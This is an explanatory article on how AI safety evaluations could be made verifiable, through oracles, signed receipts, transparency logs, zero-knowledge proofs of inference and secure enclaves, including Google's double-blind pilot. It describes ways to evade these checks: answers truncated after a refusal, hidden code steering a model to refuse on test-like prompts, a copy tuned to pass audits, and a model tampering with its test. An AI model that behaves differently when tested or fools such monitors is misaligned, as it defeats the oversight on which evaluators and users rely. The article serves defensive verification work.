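Wen and colleagues tested models on 259 markets whose outcomes users had disputed. The best model agreed with UMA's final ruling 89.6% of the time. This figure measures agreement with token holders, so a model that correctly answered "no" on a case like the Ukraine minerals market would have counted as wrong.

Caldarelli objects that AI can filter and compare evidence but can't remove an oracle's dependence on inputs it can't verify. A model asked whether a system passed a secret test would still have to rely on the evaluator's report.

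In safety testing, a developer can change its own product to suit the model that reports the result, whereas someone betting on the weather normally can't change the weather. If the model's weights are public, the developer can run a private copy, try thousands of variations of the product and submit one that the model wrongly passes. Gensyn concedes that predictable errors make an oracle easy to attack. Keeping the weights secret would make this harder, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever holds them.

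### Why safety tests are harder than prices

An optimistic oracle accepts a reported value unless someone disputes it. It would accept a false score for a confidential model tested on secret questions, because hardly anyone could dispute that score, whereas anyone can dispute a false price.

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* proposes a design that avoids paying liars for being in the majority. Future customers decide whether each validator told the truth and stop paying those who lied. But the design only handles common knowledge, which informally means facts that anyone with web access can quickly verify. If the right answer isn't common knowledge when someone asks the question, the paper defines the correct response as "Invalid". That would be the correct response to a question about the result of a secret safety test, even if every validator had run the test honestly.

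UMA can settle a dispute in days, but a dangerous fault in an AI system might take a year to appear, and the validators' stakes would have to stay locked up until then. Five validators protecting a $50 million certificate would need to stake about $83 million in total. If they could otherwise earn 5% a year on that money, the scheme would cost over $4 million a year before anyone ran a test. Using the same stakes to back ten certificates would spread the cost, but an attacker could then bribe the validators once and profit from all ten.

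Some of the questions also require judgement. In 2025, Polymarket users bet more than $200 million on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and UMA's voters settled on "no". Losing traders alleged manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied. In June 2026, a market on peace with Iran became stuck because the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities and the two sides had announced only an interim agreement. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, put the amount bet at $345 million. Deciding whether a model's risk is "acceptable" is at least as hard as deciding whether an outfit is a suit, and requiring validators to deposit more money doesn't clarify what "acceptable" means.

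People can dispute the rules even when the facts are clear. Two traders sued Polymarket in July 2026 over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin by then, but the market settled as "no" after a UMA vote. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), the traders allege that Polymarket had added language that in effect required public confirmation by the deadline. Polymarket had not responded to The Block at the time. An AI developer whose model failed a test would have a strong incentive to ask for a similar clarification.

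Open challenges would work best for claims that anyone with access to a model can disprove, such as the claim that it never reveals a user's stored password. A challenger needs only one counterexample, and the verifiers can reproduce it with little effort. But if the claim is that the model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, the counterexample may be a set of usable instructions. Publishing it so that hundreds of anonymous validators could vote would be reckless. A small panel of vetted experts could examine it in private, but then the challenger, the developer and the public would all have to trust the panel and whoever appointed it.

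## What can a cryptographic receipt prove about an evaluation?

A receipt is a signed record that ties a result to hashes of the model, the test and the scoring program. It can prove which files the result is about and that nobody has altered the record since the evaluator signed it, but not that the evaluator ran the test. A newer kind of proof, which takes much more computation, can show that a particular model gave particular answers, but it can't show that the test was any good.

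### Building a receipt

Take the evaluator with 500 secret questions again, and suppose the pass mark is 90%.

Before the test, the evaluator puts the questions and the pass mark in a file and publishes the file's hash. The questions stay secret because nobody can recover them from the hash. If the evaluator later swaps hard questions for easy ones or lowers the pass mark, an inspector who gets the file will find that its hash doesn't match the published one. The hash doesn't show whether the questions were too easy from the start or had leaked to the developer. The evaluator could also publish hashes of twenty tests and later reveal only the one that the model passed, so it should publish the developer's name and the job with each hash, and use only one test per job.

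The file also needs some random characters. If it contained only the words "pass mark 90%", anyone could hash every pass mark from 1% to 100% and look for a match.

Next, the evaluator adds a hash of the model, including its weights, hidden instructions and safety filters. A court can then detect if the developer later submits a different model and claims it is the one that passed. The hash gives little protection to a hospital that uses the model over the internet, because the hospital never receives the weights and so can't check whether the developer is quoting the right hash while serving a different model.

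A hash of the scoring program prevents the evaluator from changing the program later and claiming that it was always that way, but it doesn't show that the program scores correctly. Receipts for the τ-bench results that Chen audited would have correctly identified the scoring program, even though that program inflated the scores.

Finally, the evaluator adds the result and the time, and signs the whole record. The evaluator then can't deny having made the report, and an intruder without the private key can't change 84% to 94% undetected. But an evaluator that never ran the test can still enter 94% and sign it, and every hash in the receipt will be genuine. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts from AI providers because the signer is the party whose cheating the receipt should detect.

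Adding a hash of the model's 500 answers makes this lie riskier. The evaluator now has to invent the answers as well as the score, and an inspector with access to the model can repeat some of the questions and compare the answers.

This would also help back-checks catch small adjustments near the pass mark. If the second evaluator uses the same questions, model, scoring program and random settings, the scores should match exactly. In practice they may differ slightly. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that rounding in a language model's arithmetic depends on the software and on how the computer groups requests, and that one changed word can alter everything after it.

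Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs a receipt for a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. The receipt contains one hash of the application as the applicant sent it and another of the cleaned-up text that the model read. An auditor can use these to check whether the agency removed something important before scoring. The design relies on a chip to sign the receipt. Bicakci says the receipt doesn't prove that the score is fair or scientifically correct.

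The evaluator can still easily backdate a receipt, because the time comes from its own clock. It can just as easily run the test five times and sign only the best result. Preventing either requires a public record that the evaluator doesn't control.

### A list that nobody can quietly edit

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't alter or shorten without detection. It stores the hashes of its entries in a tree. With eight receipts, the operator hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. Repeating this step gives two hashes, then a single hash at the top, called the root, which changes if any receipt changes.

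Suppose a hospital has the root and wants to check that receipt 3 is in the log. The hospital hashes receipt 3 and asks the operator for three more hashes: that of receipt 4, the joint hash of receipts 1 and 2, and the joint hash of receipts 5 to 8. It combines them in order and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of receipts adds only one hash to this check. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, checking a receipt in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes from the operator, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

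A similar check exposes deletions. Say the log had four receipts yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was the joint hash of receipts 1 to 4, and today's root combines that hash with the joint hash of receipts 5 to 8. Anyone who saved yesterday's root can ask for the hash of receipts 5 to 8, combine it with the saved root and check whether the result matches today's root. If the operator has deleted or edited receipt 2 since yesterday, the result won't match.

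Evaluators could also register each test by entering its hash in the log before running it, which would expose unreported failures. An evaluator could still run the test privately first and register it only once it knew the model would pass.

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. The hospital sees one that includes a forged receipt, and the evaluator, who would recognise the forgery, sees one that doesn't. Each log passes all its own checks. The usual defence is to use independent witnesses, who sign a root only if it extends the last root they signed. The hospital then accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

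If it requires q signatures from n witnesses, any two groups of q must have at least

2q − n

members in common. With five witnesses and a requirement of three, one dishonest witness may be enough to support two conflicting logs. With a requirement of four, it takes three. The witnesses don't need to understand AI, because they check only that the list has grown properly and never look at whether a receipt is true.

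### Forged certificates that the logs caught

Web browsers already rely on the logs that the industry adopted after the DigiNotar break-in. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new website certificates without evidence of logging.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority that Symantec owned, had issued it. Symantec said that employees had made it for testing, and at first counted 23 such certificates. After outsiders found more, Symantec counted another 164 for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, which meant its first count had missed more than 99% of the total. An independent researcher found further bad certificates in the logs in 2017, and the main browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates the following year.

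Logs help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a widely used Cloudflare service. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, and it admitted it should have noticed sooner.

The checks on the logs themselves are strict. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, left a log run by the company DigiCert with a root that didn't match its entries, and DigiCert had to retire the log.

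An AI register could use nearly all of this machinery, but it would expose fewer false claims. An evaluator could spot a receipt that someone had forged in its name, as Google spotted the Thawte certificate. But a hospital that finds a genuine receipt for a score of 94% can't tell from the log whether the correct score was 84%.

### Proving the answers without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can verify part of an evaluation. It shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to the AI model's weights, which works like a hash. The developer can then prove that the model with those weights gives a certain answer to a certain question. If an ordinary program does the scoring, another proof can cover that step, so the final claim might be that the committed model scored 450 out of 500 on the committed test.

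The prover writes down every intermediate number in the calculation and commits to the whole table. For a 32-billion-weight model reading 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Solberg puts the table at about 600 billion entries. Checking every entry would take as long as running the model, so the proof system turns the table into polynomials, which one can picture as curves. Two different curves of degree d meet at no more than d points. If a false table gives a wrong curve of degree one million, and the checker compares the curves at a random point out of 2¹²⁴, the chance of missing the error is at most about

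2²⁰ / 2¹²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰⁴

or one in 20 million trillion trillion. Real systems combine many such checks.

*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) showed that a developer could prove a model's score on a public test while keeping its weights secret. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can send without any back-and-forth. The models tested were far smaller than current chatbots.

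By November 2026, researchers could prove that a very large language model had produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a single Nvidia H100 chip proved about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof of the same model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

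Maverick seems to be the largest model with a well-documented proving time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's biggest models have more weights than Maverick, so a DeepSeek model could arguably hold the record instead.

At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 would take about 78 minutes to prove a 500-question test with one 1,024-token request per question. The proofs would take up 9.4 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about two and a half hours. The earlier method would have needed about ten months.

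The speed is less impressive because, as Solberg points out, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one that follows the text in the request. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, but a 300-token answer would need 300 proofs, and checking 500 such answers could take 16 days on one chip. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply at once, but by a looser standard. Solberg adds that it doesn't check the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely words, and that a reply someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. In a safety test, a developer could therefore cut off an answer after its opening refusal to hide the dangerous instructions that followed.

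Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. But it doesn't hide the weights, which would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | Yes | One run of the model |
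| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request | Yes | One token by default |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | The whole reply |

The figure for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster check. The server commits to all the intermediate numbers in a hash tree, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. But checking one path can't rule out a small change elsewhere, so the method is better at detecting a server that uses the wrong model altogether.

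Even a complete proof leaves the developer with an advantage. Producing the proof requires the model's weights, so the developer will normally do it and see the secret questions. Users also have to trust the software. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol with computer-checked security proofs, and the code that runs, and that the team doesn't promise that all three match.

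### Is the proved model the one that people use?

The same kind of proof could link a test result to the model that customers get. Constantin reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to use such proofs to confirm they are testing the model being served. The hospital would compare the commitment in the evaluator's receipt with the one in a proof of an answer it had received. This would do much to fix what Ristea and Mavroudis call unbound claims, where nobody can tell which system a test result is about.

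Proving every answer would be far too expensive, since FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. The hospital could instead ask for proofs of one answer in 1,000, chosen at random after the answers arrive, which would add only 7% to 9% to the developer's computing costs. If the developer served a different model for 5% of answers, 59 such proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers.

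FlashProve and Sable both prove statements about a converted copy of the model rather than the original. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, which can round numbers differently on different computers. The proof systems require exact whole numbers, so they convert the model first. Given the same text, Sable's converted Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve's version of Maverick, the figure is about 91% to 93%.

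Many of these differences are harmless, like the choice between two synonyms. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, Sable's conversions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A gap that small could still decide a result near a pass mark. Nobody seems to have measured whether conversion changes how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A developer willing to accept some loss of quality could avoid the problem by serving the converted model to everyone.

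Song, an independent researcher, takes another approach in FlashProve-Next, which checks random samples of the original model's work and allows for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Song's system takes 105 samples from each of three pools. With 105 samples, a provider who faked half of the work would escape detection with a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of escaping at least once would be tiny.

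The method is designed to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and a threshold of one half is reasonable for that purpose. But Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. A safety evaluator would still need something stricter, because a dangerous answer can be a few words long.

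### When the evidence comes from a person or a laboratory

Many safety tests can't be scored by a program. If a model describes how to make a toxin, an expert may have to judge whether the instructions would work. The expert is then the oracle that the score depends on. The evaluator would like to prove, for example, that the experts judged at least 450 of 500 answers safe, without publishing them.

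In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in October that for some calculations involving an oracle, no proof can both convince the checker and keep the secret, so there is no general method for producing such proofs. This holds even if the checker may spend much longer on the proof than the original calculation took.

Suppose a table has one row for every possible molecule and one column for every laboratory test, with random results. A company claims to know a secret molecule that passes every test. A cheat could pick any row at random and behave as an honest company would if that molecule had passed. The checker can expose the cheat only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing what it is. So any method that catches the cheat also reveals an honest company's molecule.

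The theorem rules out such proofs only for some calculations. It doesn't affect FlashProve, because running a language model on fixed text doesn't require asking an outsider anything. It also extends to debate, in which two AI models argue before a judge. *How to Avoid Debate* had shown that a single AI model can convince a checker if the calculation tolerates a few wrong answers from the oracle, or if the oracle has a simple mathematical form. That result concerns correctness, not secrecy.

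Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, which is to have the oracle sign each answer together with its question. A zero-knowledge proof is then possible for every calculation of this kind, assuming only a secure hash function. The evaluator proves that it holds 500 judgements with valid signatures from the experts' keys, and that at least 450 of them are "safe", instead of proving what the experts would say. The checker needs only the experts' public keys.

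This solves the secrecy problem by trusting the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key private. If a bribed expert signs "safe" under a recipe for nerve gas, the proof remains valid. The relying party still has to trust someone, but now it trusts the experts instead of the evaluator. That may be an improvement, since a panel of university toxicologists could have less to gain from a pass than a firm that the developer pays.

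Unlike the oracles in the theorem, people can also give different answers to the same question. An expert who is unsure might sign "unsafe" on Monday and "safe" on Thursday, and the evaluator could use only Thursday's signature. It could also ask ten experts and choose the most lenient. Preventing such selection would require the evaluator to name the experts in advance and log every judgement.

### Certificates for single actions

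A mathematical proof needs a more precise claim than "this model is safe", such as "this payment matches the invoice". Two proposals from 2026 would attach certificates to individual actions by AI agents rather than to whole models.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a written policy into an equation that equals zero when an action complies and is positive when it doesn't. Suppose an agent may pay only the invoiced amount, and only to the approved supplier. The equation adds two squares:

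(amount paid − amount invoiced)² + (supplier paid − supplier approved)²

with each supplier identified by a number. Paying $500 to the right supplier on a $500 invoice gives zero, while paying $600 gives 10,000. The agent attaches a cryptographic proof that the result is zero, and the bank's software rejects any payment without one. The proof can hide private details, such as the contract behind the invoice.

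The certificate names the action, the policy and the version of the software that translated the policy. Gabbay acknowledges that it doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the translation was free of bugs. The paper sets out the mathematics and a plan but doesn't test a working system.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a proof checker that had to approve an agent's actions on a set of computer files before they took effect. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden commands. It blocked none of the legitimate deletions. The checker applied the written policy correctly when it approved the remaining third of the unsafe actions, because the policy did not forbid them. According to Koomullil, the records of these attacks show which conditions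 were missing from the policy.

### How long will a receipt last?

A patient's lawyer might need to rely on a receipt many years after the test, so its cryptography has to remain secure for that long. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to these newer standards by the first half of 2027, having previously planned to take several years.

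Three federal agencies had already said on December 2 that they saw no immediate and widespread threat from the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). But in a separate notice that day, one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief also notes that the companies' statement doesn't say whether elliptic curves are affected. Many of today's digital signatures depend on elliptic curves, so an evaluator can't tell from the statement whether its receipts are at risk.

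If a signature method fails, an attacker can work out the evaluator's private key from its public key and sign a false receipt with a date from before the failure. After that, nobody can tell real receipts from forgeries by their signatures alone, even if the receipts are dated before the failure.

The evaluator, the log operator and the witnesses can protect old receipts by signing the log's current root again with a post-quantum method. Because the root depends on every entry, one new signature from each of them covers every receipt already in the log. A forger who later breaks the old signature method can produce a backdated receipt, but can't add it to the tree without changing the root. They have to sign before the forgeries start, since signing the root afterwards would protect false receipts along with real ones.

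New receipts can use post-quantum signatures, which are larger than current ones, but not by enough to matter here. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes 2,420. Another standard, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, and its most compact version takes 7,856 bytes. A careful evaluator could sign every receipt with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. The two signatures together would take about 10 kilobytes per receipt.

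A failure of the hash function would be worse, because the file hashes, the log and SLH-DSA all depend on hashing. But hash functions tend to fail in stages. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an old method still in use. An evaluator who could do that might prepare an easy test and a hard one with the same hash, then reveal whichever suited them. Finding a new file to match an existing hash is much harder, and nobody has publicly done it for SHA-1. Honest receipts made before anyone learned to produce matching pairs would therefore stay useful for a while, giving their owners time to hash the original files again with a better method.

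Zero-knowledge proofs also differ in the cryptography they depend on. zkLLM's 183-kilobyte proofs use elliptic curves, and someone who broke the underlying mathematics could prove false statements. FlashProve and Sable use hashes instead, which is partly why their proofs are many megabytes long.

Re-signing a receipt can preserve its authenticity, but it can't make a model's weights secret again once they have been revealed. If somebody later breaks the part of a proof system that hides the weights, every proof the developer has already handed out could help reveal them, and the developer can't take those proofs back.

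## Can secure hardware replace trust in the evaluator?

Secure hardware can replace some of the trust in the evaluator. If a program can score the test, a secure enclave can run the test and sign the score, so nobody has to take the evaluator's word for what happened. Relying parties must instead trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever houses the machine, and the people who checked the software. Google and two outside evaluators tried the method on a commercial model in 2026, but Google supplied much of the technology, and staff at one of the evaluators still graded the answers themselves.

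An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. An attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the software in the enclave.

### How attestation works

Suppose an evaluator rents a computer from a cloud company to run its 500 secret questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that the cloud company could read the questions from memory, or run a different program and send back invented results. Enclaves are meant to prevent both.

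Secure hardware relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, an attacker can sign false attestations that pass every check.

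The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Someone who reads the memory from outside should find only scrambled data.

The machine identifies its software by hashing each layer before starting it. For example, the firmware hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the evaluation program. Changing any layer changes its hash. The chip signs the hashes together with a new public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The evaluator uses that key to set up an encrypted connection. Without this step, a cloud company could show the evaluator a genuine attestation from one machine and send the questions to another.

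A hash alone shows that the software is fixed but not what it does. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and so the same hash. The evaluator can compile the code itself or rely on someone else who has. If the cloud company has swapped the software, one honest person can expose it by publishing a different hash.

Before sending any questions, the evaluator checks that:

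1. the chip's signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate;
2. the attestation contains a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, so it can't be an old one;
3. every hash matches software that the evaluator has decided to trust.

The evaluator can't check the lowest layers this way, because chip manufacturers keep the source code of their security firmware secret. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the evaluator already trusts the manufacturer for the signature, every customer gets the same firmware, and the evaluator can reject versions that are too old.

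The hashes describe the software at the moment it was loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins. An administrator could wait until the evaluator had accepted the attestation, then log in and change the program. The software in an enclave therefore has to block remote logins and most outgoing messages.

This example also casts doubt on their own suggestion that if a model tampered with its test, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. A hash taken when the program was loaded would not obviously change if the model later altered the program in memory.

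Somebody also has to keep the list of approved hashes. Bicakci warns that an agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps the list for its own evaluations, and prefers a regulator or a consortium to keep it. In AI certification, a developer that controlled the list could add the hash of a lenient scoring program, and the attestation would still pass.

### From the audit to the hospital

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme that covers both the test and the model's later use. Its three procedures are prepare, audit and inference (running the model).

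The optional prepare procedure makes the model smaller. The developer checks an enclave's attestation and sends the enclave the encrypted model. The enclave quantizes the model, storing each weight with fewer digits, and returns the smaller copy. It also publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the original and the copy.

In the audit, the developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads its encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and produces a single overall score. It publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test.

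When a hospital later uses the model, another enclave fetches the audit records from the log. The developer loads its model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. The hospital's software checks the enclave's attestation before sending a question. Each answer comes back with a signed record linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is dangerous, the hospital can show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

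This would largely solve the problem of unbound safety claims if the hashes covered the hidden instructions and safety filters as well as the weights. But Ristea and Mavroudis note that the key-management systems AI companies would need for this don't yet exist.

The prepare procedure is the weakest part of the design because it lets a developer sell the full model based on an audit of the smaller copy. The record proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the researchers' tests, the smaller copy in the enclave gave toxic replies to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%), and the full model gave them to 13 (2.6%). With so few toxic replies, the true rates could differ by nearly two percentage points, which is a lot when the rates are about 2.5%. A developer who knew that evaluators would see only the copy could also tune the model so that the copy behaved well.

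### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. They used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which at the time ran on ordinary processors without the graphics chips (GPUs) that language models normally need.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
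| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave, full model | 202 | $0.12 |

They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure compares the two set-ups without an enclave ($2.61 and $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of that gap comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor. The enclave itself made the model only about 10% slower, but it roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine, part of which the enclave couldn't use. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

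Even the prototype's cost hardly matters for a single audit. If each answer to a 500-question test is 300 tokens long, the test takes about 23 hours and costs $8.70 in the enclave, compared with 12 minutes and 18 cents on the GPU. But the last procedure has to run for every answer to every customer. A doctor would wait almost three minutes for each 300-token reply, and few developers would accept 48 times the cost.

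The prototype shows that the procedures work, but it used a model that anyone could download. The developer had no secret weights to protect, so the experiment could not show whether a company would trust an enclave with valuable ones.

### Google's double-blind pilot

Google has run tests in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, August 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small enough to run on one Nvidia H100 chip.

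AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded, ran one test with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

The software, PySyft, comes from the nonprofit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and according to Trask and colleagues tested it on five rows of a biology dataset. A leak would have harmed nobody in that trial but could have harmed both sides in the 2026 pilot, which made the pilot a much more serious test.

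A double-blind test has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and its own code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
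5. Each uploads its real files and code, and may black out the secret parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

Reviewing code can still be useful when parts of it are blacked out, because PySyft restricts the hidden parts to functions from an agreed public list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can be confident that the hidden code won't leak the evaluator's questions, even without knowing what the code calculates.

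This method protects secrets better than it protects the result. Hidden code that only adds and multiplies can't send a question to Google, but it could detect that a question looks like a safety test and steer the model towards a refusal. To rule that out, an evaluator would have to read the code or compare the model's behaviour with that of the public version.

### Where the pilot fell short

Trask and colleagues report that AVERI could not inspect all the code in the pilot or check it against the agreed list. Gemini's code relied on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them with public ones would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit.

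The builds weren't fully reproducible either. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But the process uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild an identical copy and compare hashes.

The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company can't cheat without the chip manufacturer's help. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, which was also the developer under test. Google supplied code that AVERI couldn't read, and its services signed and verified the attestation that the enclave was genuine. AVERI was therefore relying on Google for much of the evidence that Google couldn't see AVERI's prompts.

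Nothing suggests that Google looked. But an evaluator that feared a dishonest developer would need something like another company's cloud and an independent service to check the attestation. Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines, which may be why the pilot didn't do this.

Trask and colleagues also describe no check that the weights tested in the pilot's enclave were the same as those behind Google's public service. The last procedure in *Attestable Audits* would provide this check if Google served the public from enclaves. Until then, an evaluator could send harmless prompts to both versions and compare the answers, which would at least expose a crude substitution.

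The technical paper and the announcements from Google and OpenMined give no scores. Any results from AVERI's run would have to come from AVERI's own report, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises.

The enclave kept the questions and weights secret, but AVERI alone decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. A hospital that wanted to know whether Gemini had passed would have to trust AVERI's grading as much as it would after an ordinary test. Removing that dependence would require a program that scores the answers inside the enclave, as in *Attestable Audits*, but many safety tests still need human judgement.

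Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the chips, and not from measurements in the pilot. An evaluator could easily handle an overhead several times higher. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave software, has worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on evaluations that go beyond asking a model questions. The evaluator runs its own code and data on the model's weights inside the enclave and receives only the results the two sides agreed on. This might let an evaluator examine what happens inside a model without having a copy of it.

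### Trusting the code reviewers

The evaluator's last check is that the hashes match software it trusts, and this check is only as good as the review of that software. WhatsApp uses enclaves to run AI features, such as message summaries, without letting its owner, Meta, read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in the system, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections.

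An attestation would not have revealed any of these faults, because the chip would have correctly reported which software was running and every hash would have matched. Meta was right to pay for an outside review, but many smaller companies couldn't afford one like it.

Reviews can also leave out important parts of a system. NCC Group (2025) examined Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud system for AI requests from phones. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review. They covered the system's architecture and several of its main parts, but not the platform it runs on, which uses enclaves on AMD processors. Others may have reviewed that platform separately.

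Updates make reviewing harder, because each new version of the software has a new hash. If a tenth of the 223 fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis saw for GPT-4.1 in two months came from new software, reviewers would have had about 22 versions to check. At five person-days each, the reviews would take 110 person-days every two months. Reviewers would probably look only at what had changed, which is much quicker but more likely to miss faults that arise when new code interacts with old.

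### Trusting whoever holds the machine

Researchers have broken the protections of commercial enclaves with physical attacks. Intel and AMD have generally replied that these products are not designed to withstand attacks that require physical access to the machine, although AMD issued firmware updates after one such attack in 2024.

That is a reasonable position for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, because the company guards its buildings and its staff have little to gain from the bank's data. It is less reassuring in AI certification, where a developer that runs the test in its own data centre has both physical access and a motive to see the questions or change the score.

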